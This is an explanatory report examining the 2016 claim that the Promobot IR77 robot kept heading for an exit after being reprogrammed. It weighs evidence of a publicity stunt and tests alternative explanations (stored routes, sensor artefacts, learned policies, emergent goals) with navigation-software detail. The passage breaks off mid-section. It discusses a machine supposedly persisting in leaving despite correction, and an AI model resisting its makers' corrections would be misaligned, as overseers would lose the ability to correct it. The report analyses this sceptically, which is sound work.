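# Whether a Robot That Keeps Returning to a Forbidden Exit After Reprogramming Has a Goal

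## The runaway robot of Perm: what was claimed and what was checked

Several different things could make a robot keep doing what its makers have tried to stop. It may be following a fixed route or responding to faulty sensor readings. It may still be acting on something it learned before the correction. The most contested explanation is that it is pursuing a goal nobody gave it. Engineers need to know which explanation is right because each calls for a different repair.

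The best-known reported case is Promobot IR77, a service robot from the Russian city of Perm. In June 2016 its maker, also called Promobot, announced that the robot had left a test site through an open gate, rolled about 50 metres and blocked a road for about 40 minutes. Days later the company added that engineers had reprogrammed the robot twice but that it still headed for the exit, unlike other Promobot robots. Newspapers on several continents repeated the story, but some journalists who looked at it closely suspected a publicity stunt.

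Promobots are talking attendants for shopping centres, exhibitions and similar venues. Live Science's *Artificially Intelligent Russian Robot Makes a Run for It … Again* describes a machine with speech recognition, an electronic face, prerecorded messages and a large screen on its chest. The technology writer Dormehl reported in *Russian robot escapes from lab, disrupts traffic, causes chaos in the streets* that about 200 similar robots were already at work, in countries from Ireland to China. IR77 was a prototype for the third version, which the company planned to launch that autumn. Live Science noted that the company's English-language website promised customers a promoter that "will not be confused and stray".

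### An open gate and fifty metres

Promobot told the story on its own blog, in a post whose title Gizmodo gives as "A robot fled the test site". In a passage translated on the website Laughing Squid, the company says engineers were testing whether the robot could move about on its own. One of them opened the site gates on his way to work and forgot to close them. The robot, "not seeing any obstacle", left the site, travelled fifty metres and stopped in the road when its battery ran out. Staff noticed it was gone after about 40 minutes.

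Other versions differ in the details. Global News' *Runaway Russian robot may be scrapped* (2016) dates the episode to 14 June, Quartz to 15 June. The Washington Post (2016) reported that the robot blocked traffic for about an hour. Such small differences are normal when a story passes through translation and several newsrooms. A discrepancy about how the robot got out is harder to dismiss, because both accounts came from the same man in the same week. Oleg Kivokurtsev, the company's co-founder, told a Russian news agency that an engineer had driven onto the testing ground and left the gates open, according to RT's *Robot escapes testing grounds, disturbs traffic in Russia*. He told Dormehl that an engineer had opened a door to come into the office and forgotten to close it. Rolling across a yard and through a vehicle gate is easier for a robot than finding its way out of a building. Both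 the gates and the door may have been open, but nobody seems to have asked.

The accounts also don't make clear what the robot was doing at the time. According to the company's description, which Live Science summarised, engineers were testing a new positioning system that let the robot avoid collisions while moving under its own control. Kivokurtsev said the robot "was learning automatic movement algorithms on the testing ground", a line The Washington Post also quoted. Other reports also hint that IR77's movement came from training. According to the BBC's *Russian 'runaway robot' causes traffic jam*, scientists had been teaching the machine to move around independently, and The New Daily (2016), an Australian news site, described a robot that learns from its experiences and surroundings. None of these reports explains what the learning involved. "Learning" may mean that the program improved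 itself from experience, or it may loosely mean that engineers were trying out new software. The difference strongly affects what the robot could have carried over from one version of its program to the next.

### The second attempt

About a week after the road incident, Kivokurtsev spoke to the British tabloid The Mirror. Other outlets based their reports of a second escape on that interview, but their accounts of the escape differ.

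Live Science and Global News reported that the robot reached the street, engineers reprogrammed it, and it then tried to get away again. In The New Daily's account, the robot first slipped through a badly shut gate into a yard, and reached the street on its second escape. A third version appeared in Enterprise's *Robot escapes from Russian lab, did not take over the world* (2016), an item in an Egyptian business newsletter that quotes a passage from the Washington Post. In this version, the robot was supposed to move freely about a room for an hour and then return to a designated spot. Early in the test it slipped through an open door, and a programmer caught it and brought it back. It went out to the street only minutes later.

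How much there is to explain depends on the order and timing of events. If the robot reached the street first and tried to leave again after being reprogrammed, it repeated the behavior after correction. If it reached the street only minutes after leaving through the open door, there was no time for two rounds of reprogramming in between, and the two exits show only that a robot left twice on a day when people left doors open.

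Kivokurtsev told the Russian agency Sputnik, in a sentence quoted by ScienceAlert and others, that after the reprogramming the robot "continues to persistently move towards the exit". On any of these chronologies, that sentence is the only evidence for the behaviour that made the robot famous. Taken literally, it describes a tendency inside the building, not another escape. Kivokurtsev did not say how many times the engineers had watched the robot do this, where in the room it started, or whether the door was open.

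The robot's assigned task, which received too little attention, was to roam for an hour and then go to a designated spot. Until the hour was up it had no set destination, and an open doorway was one of the directions in which it could roam (the discussion of sensor artefacts covers how often a wandering robot would leave by chance). The software probably did not mark the exit as forbidden. The engineers expected the robot to stay inside, but by the company's own account a closed gate kept it in, and once the gate was open the sensors detected no obstacle.

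### What the camera recorded

The video shows much less than the story contains. According to the BBC, a vaguely humanoid machine stands in the middle of a busy road, a traffic policeman guards it, and a man, presumably an engineer from the company, wheels it away. Keeshin's *Russian Robot Escapes Its Masters, Flees Straight Into Traffic* adds that the robot is hunched over, that bus passengers look on, and that the man, who wears plaid, jogs into the street and talks to the officer before moving the robot. The robot does not move under its own power in either description.

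The footage therefore supports only the claim that a Promobot stood in a road in Perm, traffic had to go round it, and someone came to fetch it. It is equally consistent with the robot driving itself there, an employee steering it there, or two people carrying it there. Every named source for the open gate in the reports works for Promobot. A police report might have helped, but no journalist seems to have obtained one.

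There is even less evidence for the later claims. Inverse's *Russia's Runaway Robot Might Get Put Down After It Escaped the Lab* noted at the time that it had no video of the second escape. Kivokurtsev's statements are the only evidence that the robot was reprogrammed and kept moving towards the exit.

Those statements describe the reprogramming differently. He told The Mirror, in words that Global News repeated, that the company had "changed the AI system twice", which suggests replacing the part of the software that chooses the robot's actions. He told Sputnik, as quoted in New East Digital Archive's *This freedom-loving robot keeps trying to escape a Russian lab* (2016), that it had "cross-flashed the memory" of the robot twice. Flashing a device means overwriting its permanent memory, and "cross-flashing" ordinarily means loading it with software made for a different model or version.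 Either operation could leave in place something that the other would remove, such as a stored map or a sensor's calibration. The two phrases may also be translations of a single Russian remark about updating the software. Global News paraphrased the change as "upgrades", which is vaguer. Without knowing what the engineers replaced, nobody can say what the robot's continued behaviour means.

The comparison with other robots has a similar gap. Kivokurtsev told The Mirror that other robots of IR77's make were not trying to escape, but he did not say which robots he meant or what they had been doing. Global News repeated his claim, and Inverse reported that "other versions" of the Promobot were docile. If several identical prototypes had taken the same test on the same ground with the same gate open, and only IR77 had left, the cause would have to be something peculiar to that machine, such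 as its hardware, its stored data or what it had learned. But most Promobots were earlier models that greeted visitors in malls and theatres, and we can infer little from their staying indoors about a prototype on a navigation test.

### The case for staging

The BBC mentioned in its first report that some in the Russian media thought the escape was a ploy to draw attention to the product. Chris Mills, a technology journalist, made the fullest argument for this view in English in BGR's *That Runaway Russian Robot Was Probably A PR Stunt*. Atlas Obscura's *Is the Internet's Favorite Robot a Fraud?* (2016) later put the allegations to Alexei Yuzhakov, the company's founder, who answered each one. Comparing the two articles point by point shows that some points carry more weight than others.

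Mills noticed that the robot's screen and face were lit in the photographs although its battery was supposedly dead. Yuzhakov replied that separate batteries power the display and the motor. That is a reasonable design, and anyone with access to a Promobot could have checked it. So unless the reply is false, the lit screen is weak evidence against the claim that the battery died.

Mills also doubted the route. In earlier videos the robots moved at about one mile an hour over very smooth floors, but images of the alley showed kerbs of an inch or two (about 2.5 to 5 centimetres), and he found it hard to believe that there was no stair or doorway on the way. Yuzhakov said that a Promobot can get over kerbs of up to four centimetres, which would be enough for the lower kerbs in Mills's range but not the highest. Measuring the kerbs would have settled the matter. Mills also wondered how a slow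 robot could have passed so many people unseen. At the speed he gave, however, fifty metres take less than two minutes, which weakens this objection a little. The staff would have had to overlook a short drive and then a long absence. Tech Insider found the absence stranger, because 40 minutes is a long time not to miss a costly prototype in the middle of a test.

The photographs are harder for the company to explain. Digital cameras write data into each picture, including the time and the type of camera. Mills found that Promobot's pictures of the incident had lost these data, while pictures in earlier posts on the same blog still had them. Yuzhakov said that the data had vanished in the upload. He may be right, but that doesn't explain why the earlier pictures kept theirs. The video was on Promobot's own YouTube account, and Mills could not find a copy uploaded by the eyewitness. Live Science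 noted that the blog post showed the stranded robot from several angles.

Mills traced the English-language coverage to two sources, the company's post and a write-up by Central European News, an agency that other journalists had accused of publishing false stories. But the BBC cited a Russian newspaper and a Russian television channel, and Dormehl interviewed Kivokurtsev. More outlets than Mills allowed for had done some research of their own, though it seldom went beyond asking the company.

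Promobot also had a motive to promote the story, because it advertised a robot that could move by itself well enough to escape. The company's post about the escape ended with plans to present the new model, either at the TechCrunch Disrupt conference in San Francisco in September 2016 or in Moscow at the end of that month. According to Live Science, the company had announced a week before the incident that it would show the new version in the fall. Promobot declared the escape a successful test of the navigation system, on the grounds that the robot had hurt nobody and suffered no damage.

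The story helped sell robots. In July Sk.ru, the website of the Skolkovo technology centre, where Promobot was a resident startup, reported that a British events firm, Adams Agencies, had bought five of them. The firm's consultant Adam Kushner said that news of the escape "definitely influenced our decision", because the firm would not have come across the product otherwise. He also liked that the robots "could be controlled using a handheld device". If IR77 had the same feature, a person standing out of shot could have driven it into the road in June. The sale does not prove that the escape was planned, since a company can also profit from a real accident.

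Atlas Obscura lists several more stories from the same source that summer. The day after reports that the company might scrap IR77, journalists received an email about dozens of letters begging it to spare "the robot with a character". In July the company said that it had taught a Promobot to play Pokémon Go. In August a video showed a Promobot interrupting people watching the Olympic opening ceremony with a speech about arrogance and truth. Yuzhakov said the robot had absorbed philosophers and the Bible, but Mills doubted that a firm with no record in advanced machine learning could suddenly do such a thing. The Week's *This runaway Russian robot got arrested at a political rally* covered another widely shared story, in which police tried to handcuff a Promobot. Yuzhakov said, "We do not stage any incidents in the lab."

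The most damaging item came in January 2019, when Promobot reported that a self-driving Tesla had destroyed one of its robots in Las Vegas, where the company was attending the Consumer Electronics Show trade fair. According to Dezeen's *Robot run over by self-driving Tesla on way to CES*, the company said that identical robots were travelling in a line with its engineers when one "missed its way" and drove into the roadway of a parking lot. *Did a Self-Driving Tesla Really Destroy a Russian Robot?*, a fact-check by the American public broadcaster Voice of America, rated the claim false and the video staged. It noted that the Tesla model in the video lacked the self-driving function the story required, and that the car's right turn signal comes on during the video, which requires a driver. The supposed passenger, quoted in the Daily Mail, used English that a native speaker would be unlikely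 to use. The company did not answer the broadcaster's questions. Electrek's *A robot company stages Tesla crash as a PR stunt* reached the same conclusion. In both this story and the one from Perm, one of several similar robots strays into traffic and is caught on camera.

All this makes staging the more likely explanation of the road scene, but doesn't prove it. Mills himself wrote that none of his points proved staging, and most of the anomalies have an innocent explanation that nobody tested. The Las Vegas video shows that by 2019 the company was willing to pass off a staged accident as real. It is weaker evidence about 2016, because the company would have learned from the Perm story how much publicity such news brings, whether or not the first incident was genuine. It is also possible that an employee really did leave a gate open, and that the company publicized the escape and then embellished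 it with the sequel about the incorrigible robot.

Doubters focused mostly on the incident on the road, the part of the story with pictures. The claim that the robot kept returning to the exit has less support and received less scrutiny. Navigation logs, copies of the robot's software from before and after each change, or a demonstration in front of an outside engineer could have tested it. No such logs have come to light, and there is no known independent inspection of IR77. Sk.ru reported that when the Science Museum in London asked to borrow the robot for an exhibition, Yuzhakov declined and said the company wanted to keep studying the "glitch" itself. There are no known findings from that study, and no known later admission that the company made the story up.

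### The question apart from the story

If Promobot invented the whole affair, IR77 had no goal of leaving. The puzzle remains, though, because robots do repeat unwanted behaviour after their makers have changed them, and people who watch them have to decide what the repetition means. In 2016, much of the public heard that IR77 had gone to the exit again and concluded at once that it wanted to get out. The New Daily described a "yearn for freedom" that reprogramming could not quench, and strangers wrote letters to save the robot's life. Their conclusion would have been just as doubtful if everything the company said had been true.

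A robot's *policy* is the rule that turns what it senses into what it does next. A programmer can write this rule by hand, such as "turn left if the distance sensor reads less than 30 centimetres, and otherwise drive on". A policy can also be learned, in which case it is usually a neural network, a long formula with many adjustable numbers called *weights*. The network converts sensor readings into motor commands. Even if the robot reliably turns left at walls, the network contains no written instruction to do so.

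*Training* is the process that sets the weights. In one common method, the robot or a simulation of it tries something, a program gives the result a score, called the *reward*, and a training procedure shifts the weights slightly so that actions that led to high scores become more likely. The cycle repeats, often millions of times. If the designers want a robot to reach its charging dock quickly, the program might give 1 point for reaching the dock and subtract 0.01 for each second on the way. A run of 20 seconds earns 0.80 and a run of 60 seconds earns 0.40, so the training procedure favours whatever the robot did on the shorter run. The reward is a number in the training program and involves no pleasure. After training, the robot can work without a reward, because the policy alone drives the motors. Knowing what the designers rewarded is therefore not enough to establish what goal, if any,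 the trained robot has.

In this report, *reprogramming* means any deliberate change to a robot's software, stored data, learned weights or instructions. *Retraining* is reprogramming that trains a learned policy further. News reports said Promobot's engineers had "reprogrammed" the robot, which could mean they gave it a new map, operating system or set of weights.

"Goal" is the hardest of these words, and philosophers and psychologists disagree about what it takes to have one. As a working definition, a robot has the exit as its goal if its behaviour depends on getting there, so that it finds another route when the usual one is blocked and stops going when that no longer achieves anything. If two robots roll to the same door every morning, nobody can tell them apart by watching where they go. Then an engineer puts a crate in the corridor. One robot pushes against the crate until its battery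 is empty, while the other turns round and takes the ramp by the back stairs. The second robot's detour is some evidence of a goal, though a route planner with the door stored as its destination would make the same detour. In that case the robot would still have a goal, but one the programmer gave it.

There are four competing explanations for why a robot returns to an exit after correction. It may be following a scripted path, meaning a route that stored waypoints fix in advance or that a human operator chooses. The return may be a sensor artefact, meaning that a misreading, a miscalibration or some feature of the surroundings carries the robot to the door, and nothing stored or learned in the robot favours that place. The robot may have a leftover policy, meaning that it learned earlier to respond to certain situations by moving that way, and the correction did not change those responses.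 Or it may have an emergent goal, meaning that training produced a system that pursues getting out, by varied means, although nobody specified that outcome.

The Perm story supports some of these readings better than others. A leftover policy and an emergent goal both require that IR77 had learned how to move, and the evidence for that is Kivokurtsev's remark about "automatic movement algorithms" and a few equally vague phrases in news reports. An emergent goal also requires that the robot reached the exit in more than one way, and no report describes two different routes to the same door. A sensor artefact requires only an open gate and a robot that drives on wherever its sensors detect no obstacle, which is close to what the company's own post described. A scripted path requires even less of the robot, since someone with a handheld controller could have steered it the whole way.

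## The scripted-path reading: what reprogramming replaces and what it leaves

Most robots that move on their own go to places someone has chosen for them. An engineer marks a spot on a map or types in its coordinates, and the robot drives there whenever the program calls for it. If the engineer marks the wrong spot, the robot drives there every time.

A mistake of this kind would explain the most puzzling claim about IR77, that it kept heading for the exit after two rounds of reprogramming. Developers often design software updates to keep a robot's stored routes and settings so that users don't have to enter them again. An engineer can therefore replace the whole program without changing the destination. The robot would then go to the same door, as monotonously as Kivokurtsev described, even if it had learned nothing. A person steering by remote control could also produce this behaviour,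 however many times the software was updated.

### Where a robot keeps its route

Nav2 is a good guide to where a route can go unnoticed in a robot. It is the navigation software for ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System, a free set of programs that many research and commercial robots use. Nav2 is newer than IR77, and the press reports don't name the software IR77 ran, but wheeled robots commonly divide up navigation in a similar way.

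The robot needs a map to drive somewhere, and the map is stored in a separate file. A setting in Nav2's *Map Server* gives that file's location, but a map named in the robot's start-up command overrides it. If an engineer corrects the setting but forgets the start-up command, the robot will load the old map again. Someone can also use Nav2's *LoadMap Service* to load a new map from a file or a web address while the robot is running.

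The robot also needs waypoints, the points that make up its route. Foxglove, a company that makes tools for robot developers, gives the example of two warehouse robots that do the same job. Their programs could be identical, because each robot reads its name, top speed and waypoints when it starts. RobotA goes back and forth along a corridor at up to 1.4 metres per second, while RobotB follows a more complicated route at up to 5.6.

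A planner then works out how to get from the robot's current position to the next point. Its settings control, for example, how far the robot stays from walls and what it does when something is in the way.

In ROS 2, each program keeps values like these as *parameters*. According to ROS 2's *Understanding parameters*, a value an engineer sets with the standard command while the robot is running lasts only for that session, unless the engineer saves it to a file and loads that file at the next start. So if an engineer deletes a bad waypoint without saving the change, the robot can behave properly all afternoon and return to the door the next morning because it read the old file at start-up.

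The *firmware*, a program in permanent memory below the navigation software, runs the motors and reads the sensors. It relies on calibration values to correct for errors specific to one machine, such as a compass that reads a few degrees off. Some robots also have a trained neural network for tasks such as choosing wheel speeds from camera images, and its weights are usually stored in a separate file. A person or server can also send commands over a network, and these may leave no trace in the robot's navigation files.

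The developers of ArduPilot, free autopilot software for drones, boats and ground vehicles, take care to preserve stored values. ArduPilot's *Storage and EEPROM management* describes a permanent memory with separate areas for parameters, waypoints and the boundary points of a virtual fence. The developers like users to be able to install the latest firmware and find that "everything they previously setup still works". In the project's forum thread *Update to the newest firmware*, António asked what an update would do to his vehicle's carefully tested parameters and was told he could upgrade "with your existing configuration intact".

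### What each correction overwrites

Factory robots have a similar arrangement. Epson's *Appendix C*, part of a manual for its robot controllers, has one procedure for upgrading the firmware and another for initialising it when the controller no longer works. An upgrade ends when the controller restarts, but after an initialisation the engineer must also restore the running system from a backup. This implies that initialising removes things that upgrading leaves in place.

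Engineers may use "flashing" for an operation that keeps a robot's stored settings or for one that erases them. Installing newer firmware for the same vehicle keeps ArduPilot's settings, but ArduPilot's *Parameter Reset* lists loading firmware for a different type of vehicle as one way to erase them. For example, an engineer might load rover firmware onto a drone, wait 30 seconds for the memory to clear, and then reload the drone firmware. If the cross-flashing of IR77 that New East Digital Archive reported was similar, a stored destination might not have survived, but it probably would have if the engineers only installed an update.

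The table lists the usual effect of each of six corrections. An *image* is a complete copy of what a storage device holds. Robots differ in how they divide their storage, so an engineer would have to check each entry against the specific robot.

| Correction | What it overwrites | What it can leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| Reflashing the firmware | The program that runs the motors and sensors | Settings, waypoints, calibration, maps, learned weights in separate files |
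| Restoring the robot's own backup | Settings and project files, with the versions from the day of the backup | Firmware, calibration if the engineer does not select it, any fault the backup already contained |
| Copying a sibling's image | Everything on the storage device that the image covers, sometimes including calibration | Other chips, hardware faults, commands from outside |
| Retraining the weights | The numbers in the learned network | Maps, waypoints, calibration, and some learned responses, for reasons that belong to the leftover-policy reading |
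| Changing an instruction | The current task or a single setting | All other stored data, and the old value if it is still in the start-up file |
| Replacing the memory | Everything on the part the engineer removed | Other memory, sensors, motors, remote operators, and any fault the engineer copies onto the new part |

Restoring a backup can put the fault back, even if the robot seemed to work when the backup was made, because the fault may be older than its first symptom. Suppose an engineer enters a wrong waypoint on Monday and makes a backup on Tuesday, and the robot first leaves the building on Thursday, when somebody props the door open. Restoring Tuesday's backup puts the wrong waypoint back. Epson's *Regular Maintenance Inspection* warns that data backed up after trouble has started is unreliable. A backup made before anyone noticed the trouble can be just as bad, and it is easier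 to trust. An engineer who initialises the controller can also put the fault back by restoring the saved system in the last step.

Copying the software of a healthy sibling avoids this problem but can cause another. In *Copy entire robot to new robot*, a discussion on the forum of the robot maker ABB, one contributor said that every robot has its own calibration offsets and that the chance of two robots matching exactly is less than one in a million. A robot with another machine's offsets may move accurately to the wrong place. Epson tells customers to restore a saved configuration only to the system it came from, and its software displays a warning when the system information differs. Epson says that on one of its controllers, the option to restore calibration data is off by default. This protects a robot from a sibling's offsets, but it also leaves any bad offsets in place after an ordinary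 restore. If a full restore fails, however, Epson's *Backup of Projects and Controller* instructs users to restore the calibration parameters before operating the robot, because otherwise it "will move to incorrect positions".

### What persistence shows

When a fault persists after a correction, its cause lies in something the correction did not replace, such as a file, a chip, a learned weight, a bent wheel mount, a person with a controller or the layout of the room. The persistence helps to locate the cause, but it doesn't show what kind of thing it is.

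Suppose a robot goes back to the door after engineers reflash its firmware. A stored waypoint would have survived the reflash, and so would a network whose weights sit in a separate file, whatever it had learned to do. Both explanations predict the return equally well, so it is no reason to prefer either. IR77's behaviour would be more informative if the engineers had replaced everything else that could send a robot to an exit, but nobody has said that they did.

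For this purpose, a part has not been replaced if the new copy has the same defect. This is why people are misled when they restore an old backup or install new firmware that still contains an old bug. A robot may also have two faults, either of which is enough to send it to the door. If an engineer repairs only one, the robot still goes there, and the engineer may wrongly conclude that the repaired part had nothing to do with the problem.

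Engineers learn more when a correction does change the behaviour. Carnegie Mellon University's *Reflash the robot* (2023) is the log of a team repairing a Go1, a four-legged robot. The team wrote down a prediction before each change. After they loaded one software image, a new error appeared because the robot no longer detected its memory card. They predicted that if the image was the cause, going back to a second image would make the robot work as it had before, and it did. Promobot's engineers had only a change that made no difference to their robot's behaviour.

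Even if IR77 was the only Promobot that headed for the exit, as the company claimed, the cause could still be almost anything. Robots with the same firmware and weights can differ in their waypoints, calibration, wheels and sensors, or in where staff put them each morning. They might even share a bug that shows only in the robot parked facing the door. IR77 could also have learned the behaviour, because weights that were identical at the factory diverge if each robot keeps learning from its own experience. Loading another Promobot's software into IR77 would rule out some of these possibilities, provided IR77 kept its own calibration.

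### Six metres in the wrong direction

A single wrong number can make a robot look determined to leave. Suppose engineers start every test by placing a robot on a mark on the floor. Its task is to return to a stored spot 6 metres straight ahead. An open door is 4 metres to the robot's right.

On the robot's map, the mark is at (0, 0) and the spot is at (6, 0). Directions are measured anticlockwise from the line that runs from the mark to the spot. The robot starts at the mark facing the spot, so its true direction is 0 degrees, but the settings file gives it as 90. The software subtracts 90 from 0 and turns the robot 90 degrees to the right, which would be correct if the file were accurate. The robot now faces the door. It drives 6 metres, passing through the doorway after 4, and stops 2 metres outside at (0, −6). The software calculates that the robot is at (6, 0), which is about 8.5 metres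 from its true position.

If the engineers put the robot back on the mark, it will do the same thing again. If they close the door, the robot will drive up to it and stop when its sensors detect an obstacle. Anyone watching could truthfully report that it keeps moving towards the exit. Reflashing the robot would not change this behaviour as long as the number stayed in the file. If the error had been only 10 degrees, the robot would have missed the spot by about a metre, and the engineers would probably have blamed poor driving.

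A robot with good sensors should be able to correct the error. A robot's *pose* is its position and the direction it faces, and working out the pose is called *localisation*. *Robust Monte Carlo Localization for Mobile Robots* (Thrun, Fox and colleagues, 2000) distinguishes three versions of the task. In position tracking, the software has the starting pose and only has to correct small errors as the robot moves. In global localisation, it has to find the pose from scratch. In the *kidnapped robot problem*, somebody moves the robot after the software has a good estimate of its pose, and the software gets no information about the move. This is harder than starting from scratch because the software begins with a confident estimate that is wrong. The software of the robot in the example has the same problem, although nobody has moved the robot.

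The difficulty comes from the way the estimate changes. Nav2's localiser keeps a large set of guesses about the pose, between 500 and 2,000 by default according to Nav2's *AMCL*. When the robot moves, the program shifts each guess by the measured movement and adds a little random error. It then compares the laser readings with what the map predicts for each guess, keeps more copies of the guesses that fit and drops those that don't. Thrun and colleagues give the rule that this procedure approximates:

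Bel(xₜ) = η · p(oₜ | xₜ) · ∫ p(xₜ | xₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) · Bel(xₜ₋₁) dxₜ₋₁

Bel(xₜ) is the weight on pose x at time t, which roboticists call the *belief*. The sensor reading is o, the measured movement is a, and η scales the weights so that they add up to 1. The new belief is calculated partly from the old one, so a pose that no earlier guess could have led to gets almost no weight, however well it fits the sensor reading. When every guess starts within a few degrees of the wrong direction, the program can only choose among wrong guesses. In a square room, those guesses may still fit the sensor readings, because the walls look much the same after a quarter turn.

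One remedy is to scatter some random guesses over the map, in case one lands near the robot's true position. Nav2's localiser can do this, but the feature is off by default because the two settings that control it are 0.0. Thrun and colleagues proposed drawing some guesses from the latest sensor reading, then checking them against the robot's recent movement. They tested this in simulation and on data from Minerva, a robot that gave tours of a Smithsonian museum in 1998, and reported that it recovered from kidnapping faster than earlier versions of the method. Newer tools can also set the starting pose automatically. The announcement of a webinar called *Kidnapped Robot?* advertised one that finds the pose in under half a second. But Ricciardelli (2024) noted in a thesis on the problem that no localisation algorithm is guaranteed not to fail.

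Carrying a stray robot back can itself cause the kidnapped-robot problem, in which a robot is moved without its localiser tracking the move. After a reset, Nav2's localiser starts from the last known pose by default. If staff carry a robot in from the road and reset the localiser, its first estimate may still place the robot on the road. The program also saves its latest pose, at most once every two seconds, for use in later runs. Whether the saved pose survives a complete shutdown seems to depend on whether anything writes it to a file. If it does, and staff always fetch the robot from the same place and put it down on the same mark, the robot will start with the same error and go wrong in the same way each time. Whether it heads for the door depends on the layout.

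### A person at the controls

A human operator can explain much more of the robot's behaviour than a stored route can, because a person can wait until the door is open, steer the robot round a crate, try the back stairs and give up when someone is watching. Behaviour like that reflects the operator's goal, but observers who can't see the operator will naturally attribute the goal to the robot.

The operator may also be someone the owner knows nothing about. In 2024, American owners of Ecovacs robot vacuums found them moving around the house and shouting abuse. Gizmodo described the case of one owner, Daniel Swenson, who opened the vacuum's app, saw that a stranger was using the camera and remote control, and assumed it was an error. He reset the password and rebooted the machine, but it soon began to move again, and this time a voice from the speaker was clearly yelling racist obscenities.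 Swenson had corrected his robot and it had resumed its earlier behavior, much as Promobot said IR77 did. If the intruder had kept quiet and Swenson had not looked at the app, he might have had no reason to suspect that a person was controlling it.

Other home robots have had similar weaknesses. Security testers working with the British consumer organisation Which? found that the Ebo Air, a small camera robot, came with a default administrator password. An attacker who had first broken into the home wi-fi could potentially have taken full control without the owner knowing (Which?, *Enabot Ebo Air smart robot hacking flaw found, and fixed*). Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to drive his own DJI vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He extracted the digital token meant to prove he owned it, and DJI's servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000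 vacuums in 24 countries.

Nobody has suggested that an intruder drove IR77, but its makers could have driven it to the exit themselves if it had the handheld control that a buyer of other Promobots praised to Sk.ru. Reprogramming would not rule this out, because an employee who drove the robot to the exit before an update could do so again afterwards. A record of the commands the robot received would settle the question in a way that film of its wheels turning could not.

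### When the exit moves

A detour round a crate does not count against this reading, since Nav2 can leave a stored route to avoid an obstacle and rejoin it later. Moving the exit is a much harder test. Suppose builders wall up the old door and open another on the opposite side of the room. A robot with the old door's coordinates will drive to the new wall and stop, and so will the robot with the wrong starting direction. If a robot instead finds the new door from several starting points, by routes that nobody stored, no fixed route can account for it. The engineers would still have to rule out that someone was steering it or had loaded a map showing the new door. A programmer might also have written a rule for finding doors, such as driving towards a green exit sign, but anyone who read the program could find that rule.

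## The artefact reading: sensors and surroundings that steer a robot to the door

A robot can find a new door without a stored route, an operator or a rule about doors. Most mobile robots steer by avoiding obstacles, and an open doorway is the one stretch of wall without any. It is often also the brightest part of the room and the place where the robot's map ends. Common navigation methods respond to each of these features. A robot may therefore leave a room repeatedly even though nothing in its program or training favours the exit, and it will do so again under new software that works the same way.

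### Leaving by chance

IR77 was supposed to roam for an hour, and a robot that roams entirely at random will often leave through an open door. A simple calculation shows roughly how often, using illustrative numbers that do not come from Perm.

The room is ten metres square, with a 40-metre perimeter that includes an open door one metre wide. The robot drives straight until it reaches the edge of the room, then turns in a random direction and drives on. It reaches the edge 120 times an hour, and each contact is equally likely to fall anywhere along the perimeter. This rate is plausible because a robot moving at one mile an hour, the speed Mills gave for Promobots, covers about 13 metres in the half minute between contacts.

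Each contact has a 1 in 40 chance, or 0.025, of falling in the doorway, and a 0.975 chance of falling on the wall. The robot stays in for the whole hour only if all 120 contacts fall on the wall. The chance that it leaves is therefore

1 − 0.975¹²⁰ ≈ 0.95

On average, the robot needs 40 contacts to get out, which takes 20 minutes. If the engineers run the test twice more, the chance that it leaves in all three sessions is about 86%. Rewriting its software between sessions wouldn't change that figure, as long as the new version still makes the robot wander.

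The robot will still seem persistent after the door is closed. It will reach the door about three times an hour, and engineers who have just fetched it from the street will probably notice those three contacts more than the other 117. Kivokurtsev's remark about IR77 could be an honest description of such a session.

The result depends heavily on how easily the robot fits through the gap. If the robot is 60 centimetres wide and must pass between the door posts without touching them, its centre must fall within the middle 40 centimetres of the doorway. The chance per contact then drops to 0.01, the chance of leaving within the hour to about 70%, and the chance of leaving three times running to about 34%. Chance is still a serious explanation for one escape, but a weaker one for a long series.

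If a record of the robot's contacts showed 60 of 120 at the door, rather than the three expected by chance, the robot could not be wandering at random. Even ten would occur by chance in fewer than one session in a thousand. Contacts are not quite independent, because a robot can bounce back and forth between the door and the wall opposite, so an engineer should also count the contacts on a metre of plain wall in a similar position.

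The behaviour of other robots is evidence too. If three identical robots each wandered at random for an hour in this room with the door open, the odds against all three staying inside would be about 9,000 to 1. Kivokurtsev claimed that other Promobots were not trying to escape. This would be strong evidence against pure chance if they had taken the same test, but he did not say that they had.

### Steering towards open space

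A robot that reaches the door more often than it would by chance must have some bias towards it. Several standard methods of avoiding obstacles produce such a bias.

The roboticist Oussama Khatib described the *potential field* method in 1986. The software treats each nearby obstacle as if it pushed the robot away and, if the robot has a destination, treats the destination as if it pulled. The robot moves in the direction of the combined force. In Khatib's formula, an obstacle at distance d pushes with a strength of

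F = η · (1/d − 1/d₀) · 1/d²

as long as d is less than a chosen range d₀, and beyond that range it doesn't push at all. The constant η sets the overall strength.

Imagine a workshop 4 metres deep with a roller shutter across the whole front. The robot stands in the middle without a destination, the repulsion range is 5 metres and η is 1. While the shutter is down, its push on the robot cancels the rear wall's, and the robot stays still. When the shutter goes up, nothing opposes the push from the rear wall, which is 0.075 at 2 metres. This force drives the robot towards the street, falling to about 0.015 at 3 metres from the rear wall and 0.003 at the threshold, and reaches zero when the robot is a metre outside. Nothing in the program refers to the shutter, the street or leaving.

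The method has the opposite effect at a narrow door, where the posts on either side push the robot back as it approaches, and it may never get through. Potential fields therefore better explain a robot that leaves through a wide gate, as Promobot's blog described, than one that leaves through an office door.

Johann Borenstein and Yoram Koren, who had studied this weakness, published an alternative in 1991 called the *vector field histogram*. The robot keeps a grid of its surroundings in which each cell holds a number for how likely it is to contain an obstacle. The software uses the grid to calculate how crowded each direction is, discards the directions that are too crowded, and picks the remaining gap closest to the direction of the destination. If spectators and equipment fill most of the room, the doorway may be the only gap left. The robot will then drive out even if its destination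 is inside, because the only way round the crowd starts at the door.

Simple wandering programs can have a stronger bias towards the door. Some turn the robot towards whichever direction has the longest free distance. In an empty room ten metres square, that distance is at most about 14 metres, from corner to corner, so a robot that detects 30 metres of clear yard through an open door will turn towards the door. Other programs make a robot follow the wall after touching it, as some robot vacuums do. At one mile an hour, the robot completes the 40-metre perimeter in a minute and a half and passes every door in the room.

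### Driving to the edge of the map

An exploring robot can head for the exit more deliberately than any of these. Brian Yamauchi's *frontier* method, published in 1997, is a standard way for a robot to map a building by itself. The software divides the floor plan into small squares and marks each as free, occupied or unknown. A frontier is a boundary between free squares and unknown ones. The robot drives to the nearest frontier it can reach, scans the area, updates the map and repeats the process.

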